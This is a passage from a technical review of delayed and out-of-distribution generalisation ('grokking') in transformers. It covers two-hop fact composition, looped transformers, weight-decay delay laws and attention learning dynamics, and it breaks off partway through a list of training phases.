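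Two further experiments support this account. With single ID facts left out of the training set, the model could not use OOD facts even as the first hop. The third stage appeared when the share of ID facts was 80% but not when it was 50% or 30%, presumably because there were then too few ID facts to align the OOD states with the ID states. In chains of three facts, too, an OOD fact worked only in first position.

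The network correctly answers chains it has never seen, which counts as OOD generalisation by any measure of accuracy. "Artefact" is a fair word if the question is whether the network can combine facts in general, because these answers don't show that ability and the same network fails when the unfamiliar fact comes second.

Johnston and colleagues did not find even this partial success. Their networks answered new two-hop questions only if training had included both facts in the right positions. Their one-hop and two-hop question templates also began the same way, so a shared opening is not enough to guarantee the effect. Network size may explain the difference. Their networks had at most 15 million weights and often worked close to capacity, while those of Ye and colleagues had more than 50 million.

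### Adding the missing copy

Adding the copy is the most direct test of the missing-copy explanation. Zhang and colleagues first confirmed that the upper layers do different work for single-fact and two-hop questions. When they stopped information from moving between the relevant positions in layers 6 to 8, the network still answered most single-fact questions, but its accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. For a single fact, the lower layers have already found the answer, and the upper layers only pass it on in a suitable form.

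They then gave layers 6 to 8 extra training on the OOD facts. These layers received hidden states for the entity and the relation, as they appear at layer 5 during a chain, instead of tokens. The extra training included no two-hop questions about OOD facts. It lasted only 7,750 steps, after the original 3.5 million, but accuracy improved substantially on both types of chain with an OOD second hop. The long run had evidently produced almost everything these chains required except the facts in the upper layers.

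Zhang and colleagues also tried a cruder version of the repair, in which they regularly trained the upper half of the network on the input vectors of single facts instead of hidden states from layer 5. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on chains with a familiar first hop and an unfamiliar second one, but it fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the first hop was unfamiliar. When both hops were unfamiliar, accuracy reached only about 4%.

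Johnston and colleagues found indirect support for the second copy in how much their networks could learn. Earlier work had estimated that a transformer can store about two bits of information per weight. They calculated how much a network would need to store if it learned each fact once, learned each fact twice or memorised every two-hop answer. In most of their experiments, learning each fact twice gave the best match. The estimate is rough, since they measured only about 1.6 bits per weight on single facts. Classifiers trained to find the bridge in the hidden states also did no better on networks that generalised than on those that had memorised the answers.

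Putting a fact in the right layers may not be enough. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained a language model in stages, updating different layers at each stage, so that it would store the first fact of each chain in earlier layers than the second. The model still could not combine the two facts. In the successful repair, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the internal form in which a bridge reaches them. A layer that has learned a fact from ordinary text may not recognise the bridge in that form.

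In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) make this mismatch their main explanation. Nothing in the usual training set requires the network to treat Michelle as the same entity when she is an answer and when she is an input. When they added examples in which the network repeats the bridge, standard transformers could answer two-hop questions without training on any chains. Accuracy was nearly 100% with one type of first relation, but it fell steadily as the number of types rose to nine.

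A standard transformer therefore doesn't always need chains that show each fact in second place. But it doesn't seem to perform two lookups. Lin and colleagues analysed a much simpler model whose accuracy declined in a similar way, and found that the extra examples led it to associate each head directly with the correct tail. The task also had only one type of second relation, which makes this shortcut easier to learn. Their result weakens the claim that standard transformers always fail on unfamiliar second hops, but it doesn't explain how a standard transformer could learn the general two-step procedure.

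### A grokking curve without the intended circuit

In January 2026, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* compared several training sets for networks that share weights between layers. Sharing weights allows these networks to succeed when both hops are out of distribution. The ratio of inferred to atomic facts was 18.

With the usual data, training accuracy levelled off at about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the logit lens began to show the correct bridge in OOD chains. Correct answers again came much later, as the network did not use these bridges reliably until about 1 million steps.

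Other networks received extra chains that each combined one OOD fact with one ID fact. The chains used in the test, with two OOD facts, remained new. The effect depended on where the OOD facts appeared:

| OOD facts in the extra chains | OOD accuracy | Bridge in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises late, stable after about 1 million steps | Found |
| In both positions | Rises within about 300,000 steps | Found for every correct answer |
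| In second position only | Rises late, with the usual grokking shape | Not correctly recovered |

The networks in the last row look successful by accuracy alone. The logit lens suggests that they reach their answers differently, but it may have missed a bridge in a less readable form. Experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Johnston and colleagues show that this can happen.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* provides separate evidence from further training of the same networks on 2,000 new atomic facts, 8,000 old ones and chains made only from the old ones. The networks without a recoverable bridge learned the new facts but did not combine them with old ones. The networks with the intended circuit could use a new fact as the first hop almost immediately, but could not use one as the second hop, even though they found the correct bridge.

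## Reusing the same layers makes late generalisation possible

An ordinary transformer fails on unfamiliar second hops because its upper layers have no copy of the facts they need. One remedy is to give the upper layers the same weights as the lower ones. Wang and colleagues tried this in an appendix to their study, sharing weights between the first four and the last four layers. OOD accuracy had stayed at zero in the ordinary network. With shared weights it rose, though much more slowly than ID accuracy. In April 2026, Kohli and colleagues published the most direct record so far of the sequence from fitting the training set to ID generalisation and then to OOD generalisation.

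### One block, applied several times

Their network is a recurrent-depth transformer, also known as a looped transformer. It has a block of $L$ layers and passes the input through that block $R$ times, using the same weights each time:

$$h^{(r+1)}=f\!\left(h^{(r)}\right),\qquad r=0,\dots,R-1.$$

Here $f$ is the block, $h^{(0)}$ contains the vectors for the input tokens, and the network computes its answer from $h^{(R)}$. A four-layer block applied twice does as much computation as an ordinary eight-layer transformer but has half as many layers for storing facts.

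The network can work out when Barack's wife was born by looking up Michelle on the first pass through its layers and her birth year on the second. Both lookups use the same weights, so the network can use a fact in either one even if it learned that fact only in isolation.

Reusing the same layers reduces the number of facts the generalising circuit has to store from up to 80,000, the count in the previous section, to 40,000. Those 40,000 already include every fact that the OOD chains require, so a network that learns the general solution for ID chains has most of what it needs for OOD ones.

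### Three stages in one run

Kohli and colleagues used the same amounts of data as Wang and colleagues did in their main experiment and, like them, kept 5% of the atomic facts out of every training chain. The block had four layers, and $R$ was 1, 2, 4 or 8.

With $R=1$, the network is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and its OOD accuracy stayed near zero. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which uses as much computation as the looped network with $R=2$, also stayed near zero. Extra computation alone therefore doesn't explain why the looped networks succeeded.

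The looped networks went through all three stages. OOD accuracy, the last to rise, converged after about 7,000 epochs with $R=2$ (roughly 4.3 million steps of 512 examples) and about 2,000 epochs with $R=4$ (roughly 1.2 million steps). Increasing $R$ from 2 to 4 cut the number of epochs by a factor of 3.5 but about doubled the computation per epoch, so total compute fell by less than half.

Kohli and colleagues also contrast about $10^2$ epochs for fitting the training set with about $10^4$ for OOD success. The second figure only roughly matches the 7,000 epochs for $R=2$ and the 2,000 for $R=4$, which is closer to $10^3$. If fitting took close to 100 epochs, OOD success took about 20 to 70 times as long, rather than 100 times. All these times are measured from the start of training, so they include both the ID delay and the OOD delay.

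### When the bridge and the answer become readable

An experimenter can check how a looped network reaches an answer by reading out its prediction after the first pass. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this throughout the training of two-pass networks in *DiscoLoop*. Early on, the block had memorised the answers directly, so the first pass alone gave the final answer to every training chain, while accuracy on new chains was near zero.

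When accuracy on new chains rose, first-pass accuracy on training chains fell sharply. By the end, a plain looped network answered only 8.8% of the training chains correctly after one pass, but 100% after two. The first pass now produced the bridge instead of the final answer, and the second pass used the bridge to find the answer.

Kohli and colleagues combined the logit lens with a causal test. They corrupted the head and the first relation, restored one hidden state at the position of the first relation, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. In ID chains, the bridge was readable by layer 5, and the states in these early layers affected the answer. In OOD chains, the bridge became readable only from layer 7 of the ordinary eight-layer network, which left almost no layers for a second lookup, and the answer never became readable. In the looped network, the states at every layer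 of the first pass affected the answer, and a full pass through the block remained.

### The second pass needs the bridge in a familiar form

Sharing layers gives the second pass access to the facts, but on that pass the block must also identify the bridge entity from a hidden state, whereas it learns single facts from the tokens' input vectors.

Zhang and colleagues, again using 40,000 atomic facts, measured how similar the two forms become by comparing the bridge entity's hidden state at layer 5 with its state at layer 1 when it is part of the input. The cosine similarity was about zero in an ordinary eight-layer network and 0.81 when the top four layers shared weights with the bottom four.

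The shared network reached 84% on chains of two OOD facts, although an appendix to the same paper gives the figure as about 60%. The ordinary network trained for 3.5 million steps without succeeding. At the stated batch size, that is about 45,000 epochs, more than six times as many as the slower looped network of Kohli and colleagues needed, so slowness alone is unlikely to explain the failure.

Fu and colleagues found a case where the two forms did not match well enough. They created two sets of facts that shared no entities, with 500 entities in each, and built all the training chains from the first set. Half of the atomic facts were therefore OOD, compared with 5% in the earlier experiments. After 3,000 epochs, a plain looped transformer scored 71.1% on new ID chains and 8.3% on OOD ones.

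Yet after the first pass, the network assigned the correct bridge a probability of almost 1 for both ID and OOD chains. The hidden state pointed in a different direction from the bridge's input vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.33 for ID chains and 0.27 for OOD ones. The difference between these similarities is too small to be convincing by itself, so Fu and colleagues replaced the hidden state between the two passes with a mixture of itself and the input vector of the entity it most strongly predicted. When the mixture was about half and half, both accuracies approached 100% without further training.

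Zhang and Chen confirmed the point in their own looped network by changing only the form in which it passed on the bridge. When the network passed the bridge on as an input vector, OOD accuracy averaged 99%. When it passed on a hidden state, OOD accuracy never exceeded about 3%, even though the network identified at least 99.9% of the OOD bridges. Accuracy on ID chains stayed above 90%, so the second pass had learned to read hidden states only for entities that had served as bridges in training.

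It is less clear why ordinary training produced the match in only some experiments. Fu and colleagues used only two training chains per ID fact, compared with 7.2 in the experiments with 40,000 facts. Zhang and Chen tried two and four chains per fact, and their plain looped network never exceeded 1.2% on OOD chains.

The plain looped networks may also have scored low because their training ended too soon. They were trained for 3,000 epochs on 20,000 examples, or 60 million examples counting repeats, while the $R=2$ network of Kohli and colleagues needed about 2.2 billion to converge. But other looped designs did generalise with the same amount of training, so the plain version is at least much slower on this task.

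### Architecture, data and time

These experiments suggest that the architecture affects whether training favours a solution that also works for OOD chains and, if it does, that the length of training determines whether this solution appears before the run ends. A looped network can therefore score zero because it was stopped early, while an ordinary network trained for ten times as long can score zero because its training doesn't favour such a solution.

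The first claim is too strong if it means that ordinary transformers can never generalise this way. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got a standard eight-layer transformer to do so by changing only the training data. They added a second copy of every atomic fact with a meaningless token in front, so that its relation sat where the second relation sits in a chain, but they added no chains containing OOD facts. In a small world of 200 entities, OOD accuracy rose after a delay and eventually became perfect, while the same network trained on the original data stayed near zero.

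Three variations show what this result depended on:

- When only the OOD facts appeared in the shifted format, the network did not generalise to OOD chains.
- When all the ID facts but only some of the OOD facts appeared in it, OOD generalisation was partial.
- Without any training chains, the network failed on ID and OOD chains alike.

Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format links OOD facts to the second lookup the network learned from ID chains. It isn't obvious why the link forms, since the lower layers could handle a shifted fact on their own and leave the upper layers unchanged. Still, the result means that architecture and data together determine whether training favours the OOD solution. Sharing layers favours that solution, and the experimenter doesn't need to know where in the sequence the second lookup happens.

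### Longer chains than in training

Kohli and colleagues also tested the shift to chains longer than those in training, where every fact may already have appeared in a chain.

Their first version of this test was misleading because the networks had learned a shortcut. The last few relations often determined the answer almost regardless of where the chain began. Networks trained on chains of up to 40 facts seemed to handle 80, but when the researchers replaced individual hidden states, only those near the end of the chain made much difference.

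They therefore rebuilt the data with 200 entities and 10 relations, making each relation a permutation, so that it never maps two entities to the same entity. Following the same sequence of relations from different starting entities then always gives different answers, and the network has to follow the whole chain.

Training followed a curriculum that began with chains of two facts and added one fact each time the network's accuracy passed a threshold. Training ended if the network failed to reach the threshold. Chains longer than the last length it had learned counted as OOD.

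One network, trained with a varying number of passes, took more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four facts. It then progressed to chains of 19 facts with very few additional steps. Most of the training time apparently went into finding a procedure the network could repeat.

With the same number of passes as in training, every network failed on chains much longer than it had learned. Extra passes at test time helped, but only in networks trained with more than four:

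| Passes in training | Longest training chains | Longest chains handled with extra passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 facts | 17 facts |
| 8 | 16 facts | 24 facts |
| 6 | 12 facts | 14 facts |
| 8 | 12 facts | 19 facts |
| Varied at random | 12 facts | 19 facts |

The last three rows are the fairer comparison, because those networks had the same training data. More passes in training extended the range even when the training chains did not get longer. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency more generally, finding that OOD performance can keep improving with the number of training passes after ID performance has levelled off.

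The networks developed the ability to extrapolate during training. When they had learned only two-fact chains, they could not yet handle longer ones. The ratio between the longest chains they could handle and the longest they had learned rose later. The curriculum kept changing the training data, so this is not a clean example of delayed OOD generalisation. The crossing time also depends on the number of passes at test time. The same checkpoint can fail with eight passes and succeed with twelve, so testing with only one number of passes may record a failure that more passes would fix.

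### Too many passes

Too many passes reduce accuracy, a problem known as overthinking. Kohli and colleagues tracked the difference between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. This margin rose with each pass up to a peak and then declined. The peak was lower for longer chains, so the chains that need the most passes are also the most easily harmed by extra ones. Varying the number of passes during training made the decline much slower.

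Stopping at the right time also helps. Let $p_t$ be the network's probabilities for the possible answers after pass $t$. Kohli and colleagues stop when

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1})<0.01\quad\text{and}\quad H(p_t)<3.$$

The first condition requires the probabilities to have almost stopped changing. The second requires their entropy to be low enough that the prediction is reasonably certain. The first condition alone often stopped the network too early, when its predictions had stabilised but were still uncertain.

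*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) attributes overthinking to noisy updates that overwrite correct intermediate results, which are then hard to recover in later passes. For the simpler task of deciding which points in a graph are connected, *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) derives limits on how far extra passes can help. The same learned update carries information further and determines when more passes become harmful.

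Pretrained looped language models respond differently to additional passes. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) ran Ouro-1.4B for six passes, although it was trained with four. Its accuracy at predicting the next token of mathematics problems fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. Another looped model, Huginn, improved from 45.4% to 62.0% over its passes.

Results also depend heavily on the seed. When Kohli and colleagues trained five networks with $R=5$ and standard initial weights, one gained nothing from extra passes, one gained steadily, and three gained to varying degrees but then got worse. Setting some of the initial weights to zero made the results more consistent. On binary addition, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that some looped networks handled inputs far longer than those in training, while others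 failed just beyond the training lengths. The looped networks' OOD accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 to 12 percentage points, compared with less than one point for ordinary transformers, which failed consistently.

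## How weight decay affects the length of the delay

Weight decay can change the length of the delay more than tenfold, as Sheppard and colleagues showed in their modular division runs. Several papers from 2026 give formulas for the delay. But nearly all of this work concerns the ID delay, and a setting that shortens the ID delay does not necessarily shorten the OOD delay.

### Why the weights keep changing

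Cross-entropy stays above zero even when every training answer is right, and greater confidence always lowers it further. On its own it therefore pushes the weights to grow without limit, while weight decay pushes them to shrink. In the version that Varma and colleagues analyse, training minimises

$$L+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2,$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ is the weight norm and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. The weights settle only where the two pushes balance, and they may take a long time to get there after training accuracy has reached 100%.

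### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same output scores with a smaller weight norm. Suppose a memorising circuit needs a norm of 30 to reach a given confidence and a generalising circuit needs only 20. The decay term is then $450\lambda$ for the memorising circuit and $200\lambda$ for the generalising one. The training cross-entropy is the same for both, so the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

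This produces a delay only under three conditions. Both circuits must fit the training set but only one may generalise, the generalising circuit must be more efficient, and it must form more slowly. To check that these conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues built a toy model in which both circuits are fixed lookup tables and training adjusts only the strength of each. When all three conditions held, test loss fell late. When the generalising table was less efficient, test loss never fell. When the two tables gained strength at the same speed, test loss fell at the same time as training loss.

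They also measured efficiency in one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random answers can only memorise, and the more examples they had to memorise, the larger the weight norm they needed for the same output scores. Networks that had learned the general rule needed the same norm whatever the size of the training set. A larger training set therefore increases the advantage of generalising. However, results varied a lot between seeds, and the most efficient memorising circuits were more efficient than some of the generalising ones.

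The value of $\lambda$ does not affect which circuit needs the smaller norm, so the theory predicts that stronger decay will change how soon the network switches circuits but not which circuit it ends up using. In one test, Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the whole addition table and continued training them on a small part of it. Final test accuracy depended heavily on the size of that part but hardly at all on the strength of the decay.

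The theory explains why the network switches, but not how long the delay lasts, because it leaves open why the generalising circuit forms slowly. Its biggest limitation, according to Varma and colleagues, is that it doesn't cover grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent is also biased towards efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay, and that the speed of the switch depends on the sum of the two effects. That would fit the modular division runs, where the network still generalised without weight decay, but after a much longer delay.

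### A timescale from two settings

A rough timescale follows from the learning rate $\eta$ and the decay strength $\lambda$. If nothing else acts on a weight, decay multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, so after $t$ steps it has shrunk by a factor of

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^t\approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}.$$

It takes about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps for the weight to shrink by a factor of $e$, which means losing 63% of its size:

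| Learning rate $\eta$ | Decay strength $\lambda$ | Steps to shrink by a factor of $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1 | 1,000 |

Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and a decay strength of 0.1 in their two-hop experiment, and their network took roughly 700,000 steps to reach near-perfect ID accuracy. That is about seven times $1/(\eta\lambda)$, which is a plausible delay for a process driven by weight decay, though the comparison does not explain why the factor is seven. Decay alone would shrink every weight about 1,100-fold over that time and erase everything the network had learned, but the gradient of the loss keeps restoring the weights the network needs to answer the training examples.

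The timescale is still useful for deciding how long to train. At the settings of the two-hop experiment, 50,000 steps of weight decay alone would shrink a weight to 61% of its original size, so a run of that length may end before decay has had much effect.

### Three delay laws from 2026

Three papers with several authors in common turn this idea into formulas. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, March 2026) treats the delay as the time that decay needs to shrink the weights from the size at which the network memorises to the smaller size at which it generalises. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, May 2026) adapts the formula to AdamW, the optimiser used in most of these experiments, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (June 2026), Truong,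 Doan and colleagues held the norm at chosen values and measured how long networks took to generalise.

| | March | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | $\Delta_{\text{ID}}\sim\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{ID}}\approx\frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}$ | $t_{\text{ID}}\propto e^{\alpha\rho}$ |
| Tasks | Modular addition and multiplication, sparse parity | Modular addition and multiplication, sparse parity | Modular addition, sparse parity |
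| Intervention | None on the norm; varies $\eta$, $\lambda$, the modulus and the optimiser | Freezes the norm or removes decay once the training set is fitted | Holds the norm at a fixed value |
| Mean prediction error | 34.6% (60 seeds) | 17.7% (26 runs) to 23.3% (46 runs) | None reported, only how well the curve fits |

$V=\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ is the squared weight norm. $V_{\text{mem}}$ is its value when the network has fitted the training set, $V_\star$ its value when validation accuracy rises, and $V_{\text{post}}$ its value after generalisation. $\gamma$ is the rate at which $V$ shrinks per step, and $\kappa$ is a measured correction for AdamW. In the June formula, $\rho$ is the held norm divided by the norm at which freely trained networks generalise. In sparse parity, the network must determine whether a few relevant bits among many contain an odd or even number of ones.

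The March paper's formula holds only up to a constant factor. In 293 runs, the delay was roughly inversely proportional to both $\lambda$ and $\eta$, as the formula requires. On sparse parity, the norm grew instead of shrinking after the network fitted the training set, and none of the 15 runs showed a delay.

Ten of the March runs used $\eta=10^{-3}$ and $\lambda=1$. Their mean delay was 1,000 steps, which equals $1/(\eta\lambda)$, but the match is partly coincidence. The formula gives 1,251 steps, because the logarithm lengthens this time by a factor of about 1.75, while the measured rate $\gamma$, about 1.4 times $\eta\lambda$, shortens it. The recorded times are also all multiples of 200 steps, which is coarse for a delay this short.

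The mathematical part of the March paper is mainly about how fast the norm falls. Linking this to validation accuracy requires further assumptions, including that the network behaves almost like a linear model near the memorising solution. The paper's condition for guaranteeing this behaviour requires a width well above 2,000, but the networks had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues argue that the condition is stricter than necessary, because the norm still followed an exponential curve almost perfectly.

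### Freezing the norm and holding it high

Because $V$ is a square, weight decay alone would shrink it at a rate of $2\eta\lambda$. In the May experiments with one-layer transformers, $V$ shrank at about a quarter of that rate ($\kappa \approx 0.24$). The March paper found a rate roughly three times as high as the May paper's, but it fitted a curve that levels off at a minimum norm. The May paper fitted a plain exponential, which underestimates the rate if there is a minimum. The value of $\kappa$ therefore depends partly on the choice of curve.

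Even so, the May formula predicts delays fairly well. Truong and colleagues set $\kappa$ and $V_\star$ from a single combination of settings and used them to predict runs with other learning rates and decay strengths. The delays covered a 41-fold range, and the mean error of 17.7% was about as large as the variation between seeds. The formula was less accurate for other problem sizes, with an error of 67% for the smallest modulus (53).

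One experiment tested whether the fall in the norm matters. After the networks had fit the training set, the norm was frozen in three runs and weight decay was switched off in three others. None of these six networks generalised before training ended, while all three networks in the unmodified runs did.

For the network's answers to change, the weights must also change direction, not only shrink. If every weight shrinks by the same factor, the output scores shrink together and the highest-scoring answer stays nearly the same. In successful runs, the direction of the weights turned by about 47° between the time the network fitted the training set and the time validation accuracy rose. In the six blocked runs, it turned by only about 12°. The May paper therefore treats both the shrinking and the turning as necessary.

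The June experiment casts doubt on whether the frozen networks could never have generalised. Truong and colleagues rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm constant, and networks generalised at almost every norm they tried. They just took much longer at higher ones:

| Held norm $\rho$ | Two-layer feed-forward network | One-layer transformer without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 steps | 718 steps |
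| 1.00 | 4,077 steps | 6,608 steps |
| 1.15 | 13,426 steps | 73,966 steps |

These are median times from the start of training to 90% test accuracy, so they include the time to fit the training set. In the feed-forward network, $\alpha$ is about 7.5, so a 10% higher norm roughly doubles the time. In the transformer, $\alpha$ is about 15, and the same increase more than quadruples it. The growth slows at the highest norms tested.

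At $\rho=1.30$, no feed-forward network generalised within 20,000 steps, but most did within 30,000. An experimenter who stopped at 20,000 steps could easily have concluded that a high norm prevents generalisation. The frozen runs in the May paper might also have generalised with more training.

The logarithm in the earlier formulas and the exponential in the June one are compatible because they describe different experiments. In the March and May formulas, the norm can fall, and the delay is the time it takes to fall far enough. In the June experiment, the norm cannot fall, so the network has to find the general solution at a norm where finding it is slow. Changing the norm once and then letting training continue made little difference, because training soon brought the norm back.

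Only the delay at high norms is evidence of a separate effect, because holding the norm below its usual value shortened training by no more than stronger weight decay did. On sparse parity, even the delay at high norms was no longer than weak weight decay would produce.

The exponential law also holds only without LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a network's internal vectors to a standard size. Scaling the weights before LayerNorm has little effect on the output. In a transformer with LayerNorm, holding the norm of one group of weights high delayed generalisation by at most a factor of two. Most transformers use some such normalisation, so the strong form of the law does not describe them. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge other groups' experiments in which networks grokked without weight decay while their weight norm increased.

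### Proofs in linear models

Xu and colleagues proved where a delay of about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ comes from in a linear model, using ridge regression with more features than training examples. In this setting, some directions in weight space have no effect on the model's outputs on the training examples, so the training error cannot correct the weights in those directions. These weights keep their random starting values, which make predictions on new examples worse, until weight decay shrinks them.

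The proof has three stages. Training error falls quickly, test error stays high long after that, and test error eventually becomes small if there are enough training examples. Let $t_1$ be the last step at which the training error is at least $\epsilon$, and $t_2$ the first step at which the test error is at most $\epsilon$. For normally distributed features,

$$t_1\le\frac{n\,\ln(14m\nu^2/\epsilon)}{2\eta\sigma},\qquad t_2\ge\frac{1}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{(m-n)\nu^2}{8m\epsilon},$$

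where $n$ is the number of training examples, $m$ the number of features, $\nu^2$ the variance of the initial weights and $\sigma$ a positive number that depends on the training inputs.

The decay strength $\lambda$ appears only in the bound on $t_2$. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the minimum time to generalisation and leaves the limit on the fitting time unchanged, so a small enough $\lambda$ can make the delay arbitrarily long. In one of the paper's standard settings, with 100 examples, 1,000 features, $\nu^2=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$, $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=10^{-4}$, the test error cannot reach 0.01 before about step 12,000, compared with a $1/(\eta\lambda)$ of 10,000. In experiments, small nonlinear networks responded similarly to these settings.

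Delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay, as Gning and Dohmatob (2026) proved in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*. Their classifier receives one faint feature that always identifies the correct class and $d$ features of noise. It can quickly get most of the $n$ training examples right by using chance patterns in the noise. But the weight on the useful feature, which is the product of two trainable numbers, grows slowly because the feature is faint.

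Without weight decay, and with fewer noise features than examples, the time to reach a target test accuracy is approximately

$$T\approx\frac{1}{2\varepsilon(1-d/n)}\log\frac{(1-\theta_0)\,\delta}{\theta_0\,(1-\delta)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the useful feature, $\theta_0$ is its contribution to the output at the start, and $\delta$ is the contribution needed for the target accuracy. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. A feature half as strong takes twice as long to learn.

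In this model, weight decay makes the delay longer. The paper's experiments include one with 400 examples, 360 noise features and $\varepsilon=0.01$. If the useful feature starts with a contribution of 0.01, the full formula gives these times to 95% test accuracy:

| Decay strength $\lambda$ | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,100 |
| $10^{-4}$ | about 3,900 |
| $10^{-3}$ | never |

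Relying on a faint feature takes large weights. To rely fully on the useful feature, the classifier needs weights with a squared norm of 200, whereas fitting the noise takes only about 9, so the generalising solution is the less efficient one here. Without weight decay, the classifier still learns it, but only because the noise features cannot fit all the training labels exactly, which leaves an error that the useful feature can reduce.

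### Whether the laws carry over to the OOD delay

Weight decay shortens the ID delay when the solution that generalises in distribution has a smaller norm than the memorising one. The OOD delay involves a switch between two solutions that both generalise in distribution, such as MOVE-FIRST and MOVE-MAIN. Weight decay will shorten this delay only if the solution that handles the shift has the smaller norm.

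The norm laws don't fit the OOD delay in a linear classifier studied by Vedantam and colleagues. They trained it without weight decay on points spread across a square. Accuracy on new points from the same square reached 100% within about 100 epochs. On test points very close to the class boundary, accuracy rose, dipped and recovered only after about 100,000 epochs. The recovery depends on growing weights, so a formula based on a shrinking norm cannot describe it. Vedantam and colleagues leave open how weight decay would affect the delay. It would limit the weight growth needed for recovery, but it could also shrink the boundary's misplaced offset.

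The evidence from transformers is no more encouraging. The March and May laws both require the norm to fall, but in the grammar experiments of Murty and colleagues it rose during training and did not distinguish the successful depth from the others. Weight decay may affect which rule a model learns, since it was one of the settings that predicted the rule in the bracket experiments of Li and colleagues. However, that result does not separate the effect of weight decay from that of depth. Weight decay can also reduce accuracy on inputs longer than those in training.

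Researchers could measure which grammatical rule is more efficient, and so which one weight decay favours, by comparing the weight norms of networks that each learned only one rule, at the same level of confidence. Ahuja and colleagues produced networks with no detectable trace of the competing rule by adding training examples that fit only one of the two. Varma and colleagues made a similar comparison between memorising and generalising circuits.

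For two-hop questions, stronger weight decay might shorten the ID delay in both ordinary and looped transformers, but the OOD delay only in looped ones. Unlike a looped transformer, an ordinary one needs to store extra copies of OOD facts, and weight decay should work against storing them.

An experimenter could test this by varying $\lambda$ while keeping everything else fixed and recording $t_{\text{train}}$, $t_{\text{ID}}$ and $t_{\text{OOD}}$ for every seed. If stronger decay merely speeds up all learning after the model has fitted the training set, the ID and OOD delays should shrink by the same factor. If the solution that handles the shift needs a larger norm, stronger decay should make the ID crossing happen earlier and the OOD crossing happen later or not at all.

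## What changes inside the network while accuracy stands still

Circuit efficiency explains why weight decay eventually favours a general solution, but not why that solution forms so slowly. Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, argue that attention is the part of a transformer that learns slowly. Once the network has memorised its training examples, it makes almost no errors on them, so it gets almost no information about which positions to attend to.

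### How much attention a correct answer needs

Hidajat and colleagues analyse a transformer with one layer and one attention head, followed by a small feed-forward network. The answer depends on a few positions, the same ones in every example. In modular addition, the input is a start marker, the first number, a plus sign, the second number and an equals sign, so two of the five positions matter. At the equals sign, attention mixes all five into one vector,

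$$h=\sum_j\alpha_j v_j,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of attention that goes to position $j$ and $v_j$ is the vector for the token there. The feed-forward network receives only $h$.

Take two problems that differ in one number, such as 3 + 5 and 4 + 5. They have different answers, so the feed-forward network must produce different outputs for them. But if the first number gets only 1% of the attention, changing it from 3 to 4 barely changes $h$. Suppose that the outputs must differ by at least $c$, that the feed-forward network can magnify a difference by at most a factor of $K$, and that $\Delta$ is the greatest possible distance between the number's vector and the weighted average of the others. The attention shares in the two problems, $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$, must then satisfy

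$$\alpha+\alpha'\ \ge\ \frac{c}{K\Delta}.$$

The theorem in the paper also requires each share to reach this threshold on every input, but the proof establishes only the condition on the sum. The proof takes the limit on $K$ from earlier work on weight norms. The theorem includes the converse, that enough attention and a suitable weight norm guarantee zero test error, but this assumes that the feed-forward network will then find the general solution.

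In modular addition, the attention condition may be easy to meet. A network that spreads its attention evenly already gives each number 20%, which could be enough if the threshold is low.

### How memorised answers suppress the attention gradient

The gradient of the loss tells the optimiser how to change each weight. With cross-entropy, its value for the correct answer's score is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and that a small increase in the attention score of an informative position widens the gap between their scores by half as much. The gradient for the attention score is then $-0.5(1-p)$:

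| Probability of the correct answer | Loss | Gradient for the answer's score | Gradient for the attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.511 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

The attention gradient is 400 times smaller in the second row, although attending to the informative position would help the answer's score just as much. Hidajat and colleagues prove a general upper limit,

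$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_j}\right|\le 2K\lVert W_V\rVert\sqrt{2L},$$

where $\ell_j$ is the attention score of position $j$, $L$ is the loss and $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the vectors $v_j$. The limit is loose. Between the two rows of the table it falls only about 23-fold.

They divide training into four phases:

1. The feed-forward network memorises the training answers while attention is still poorly directed.
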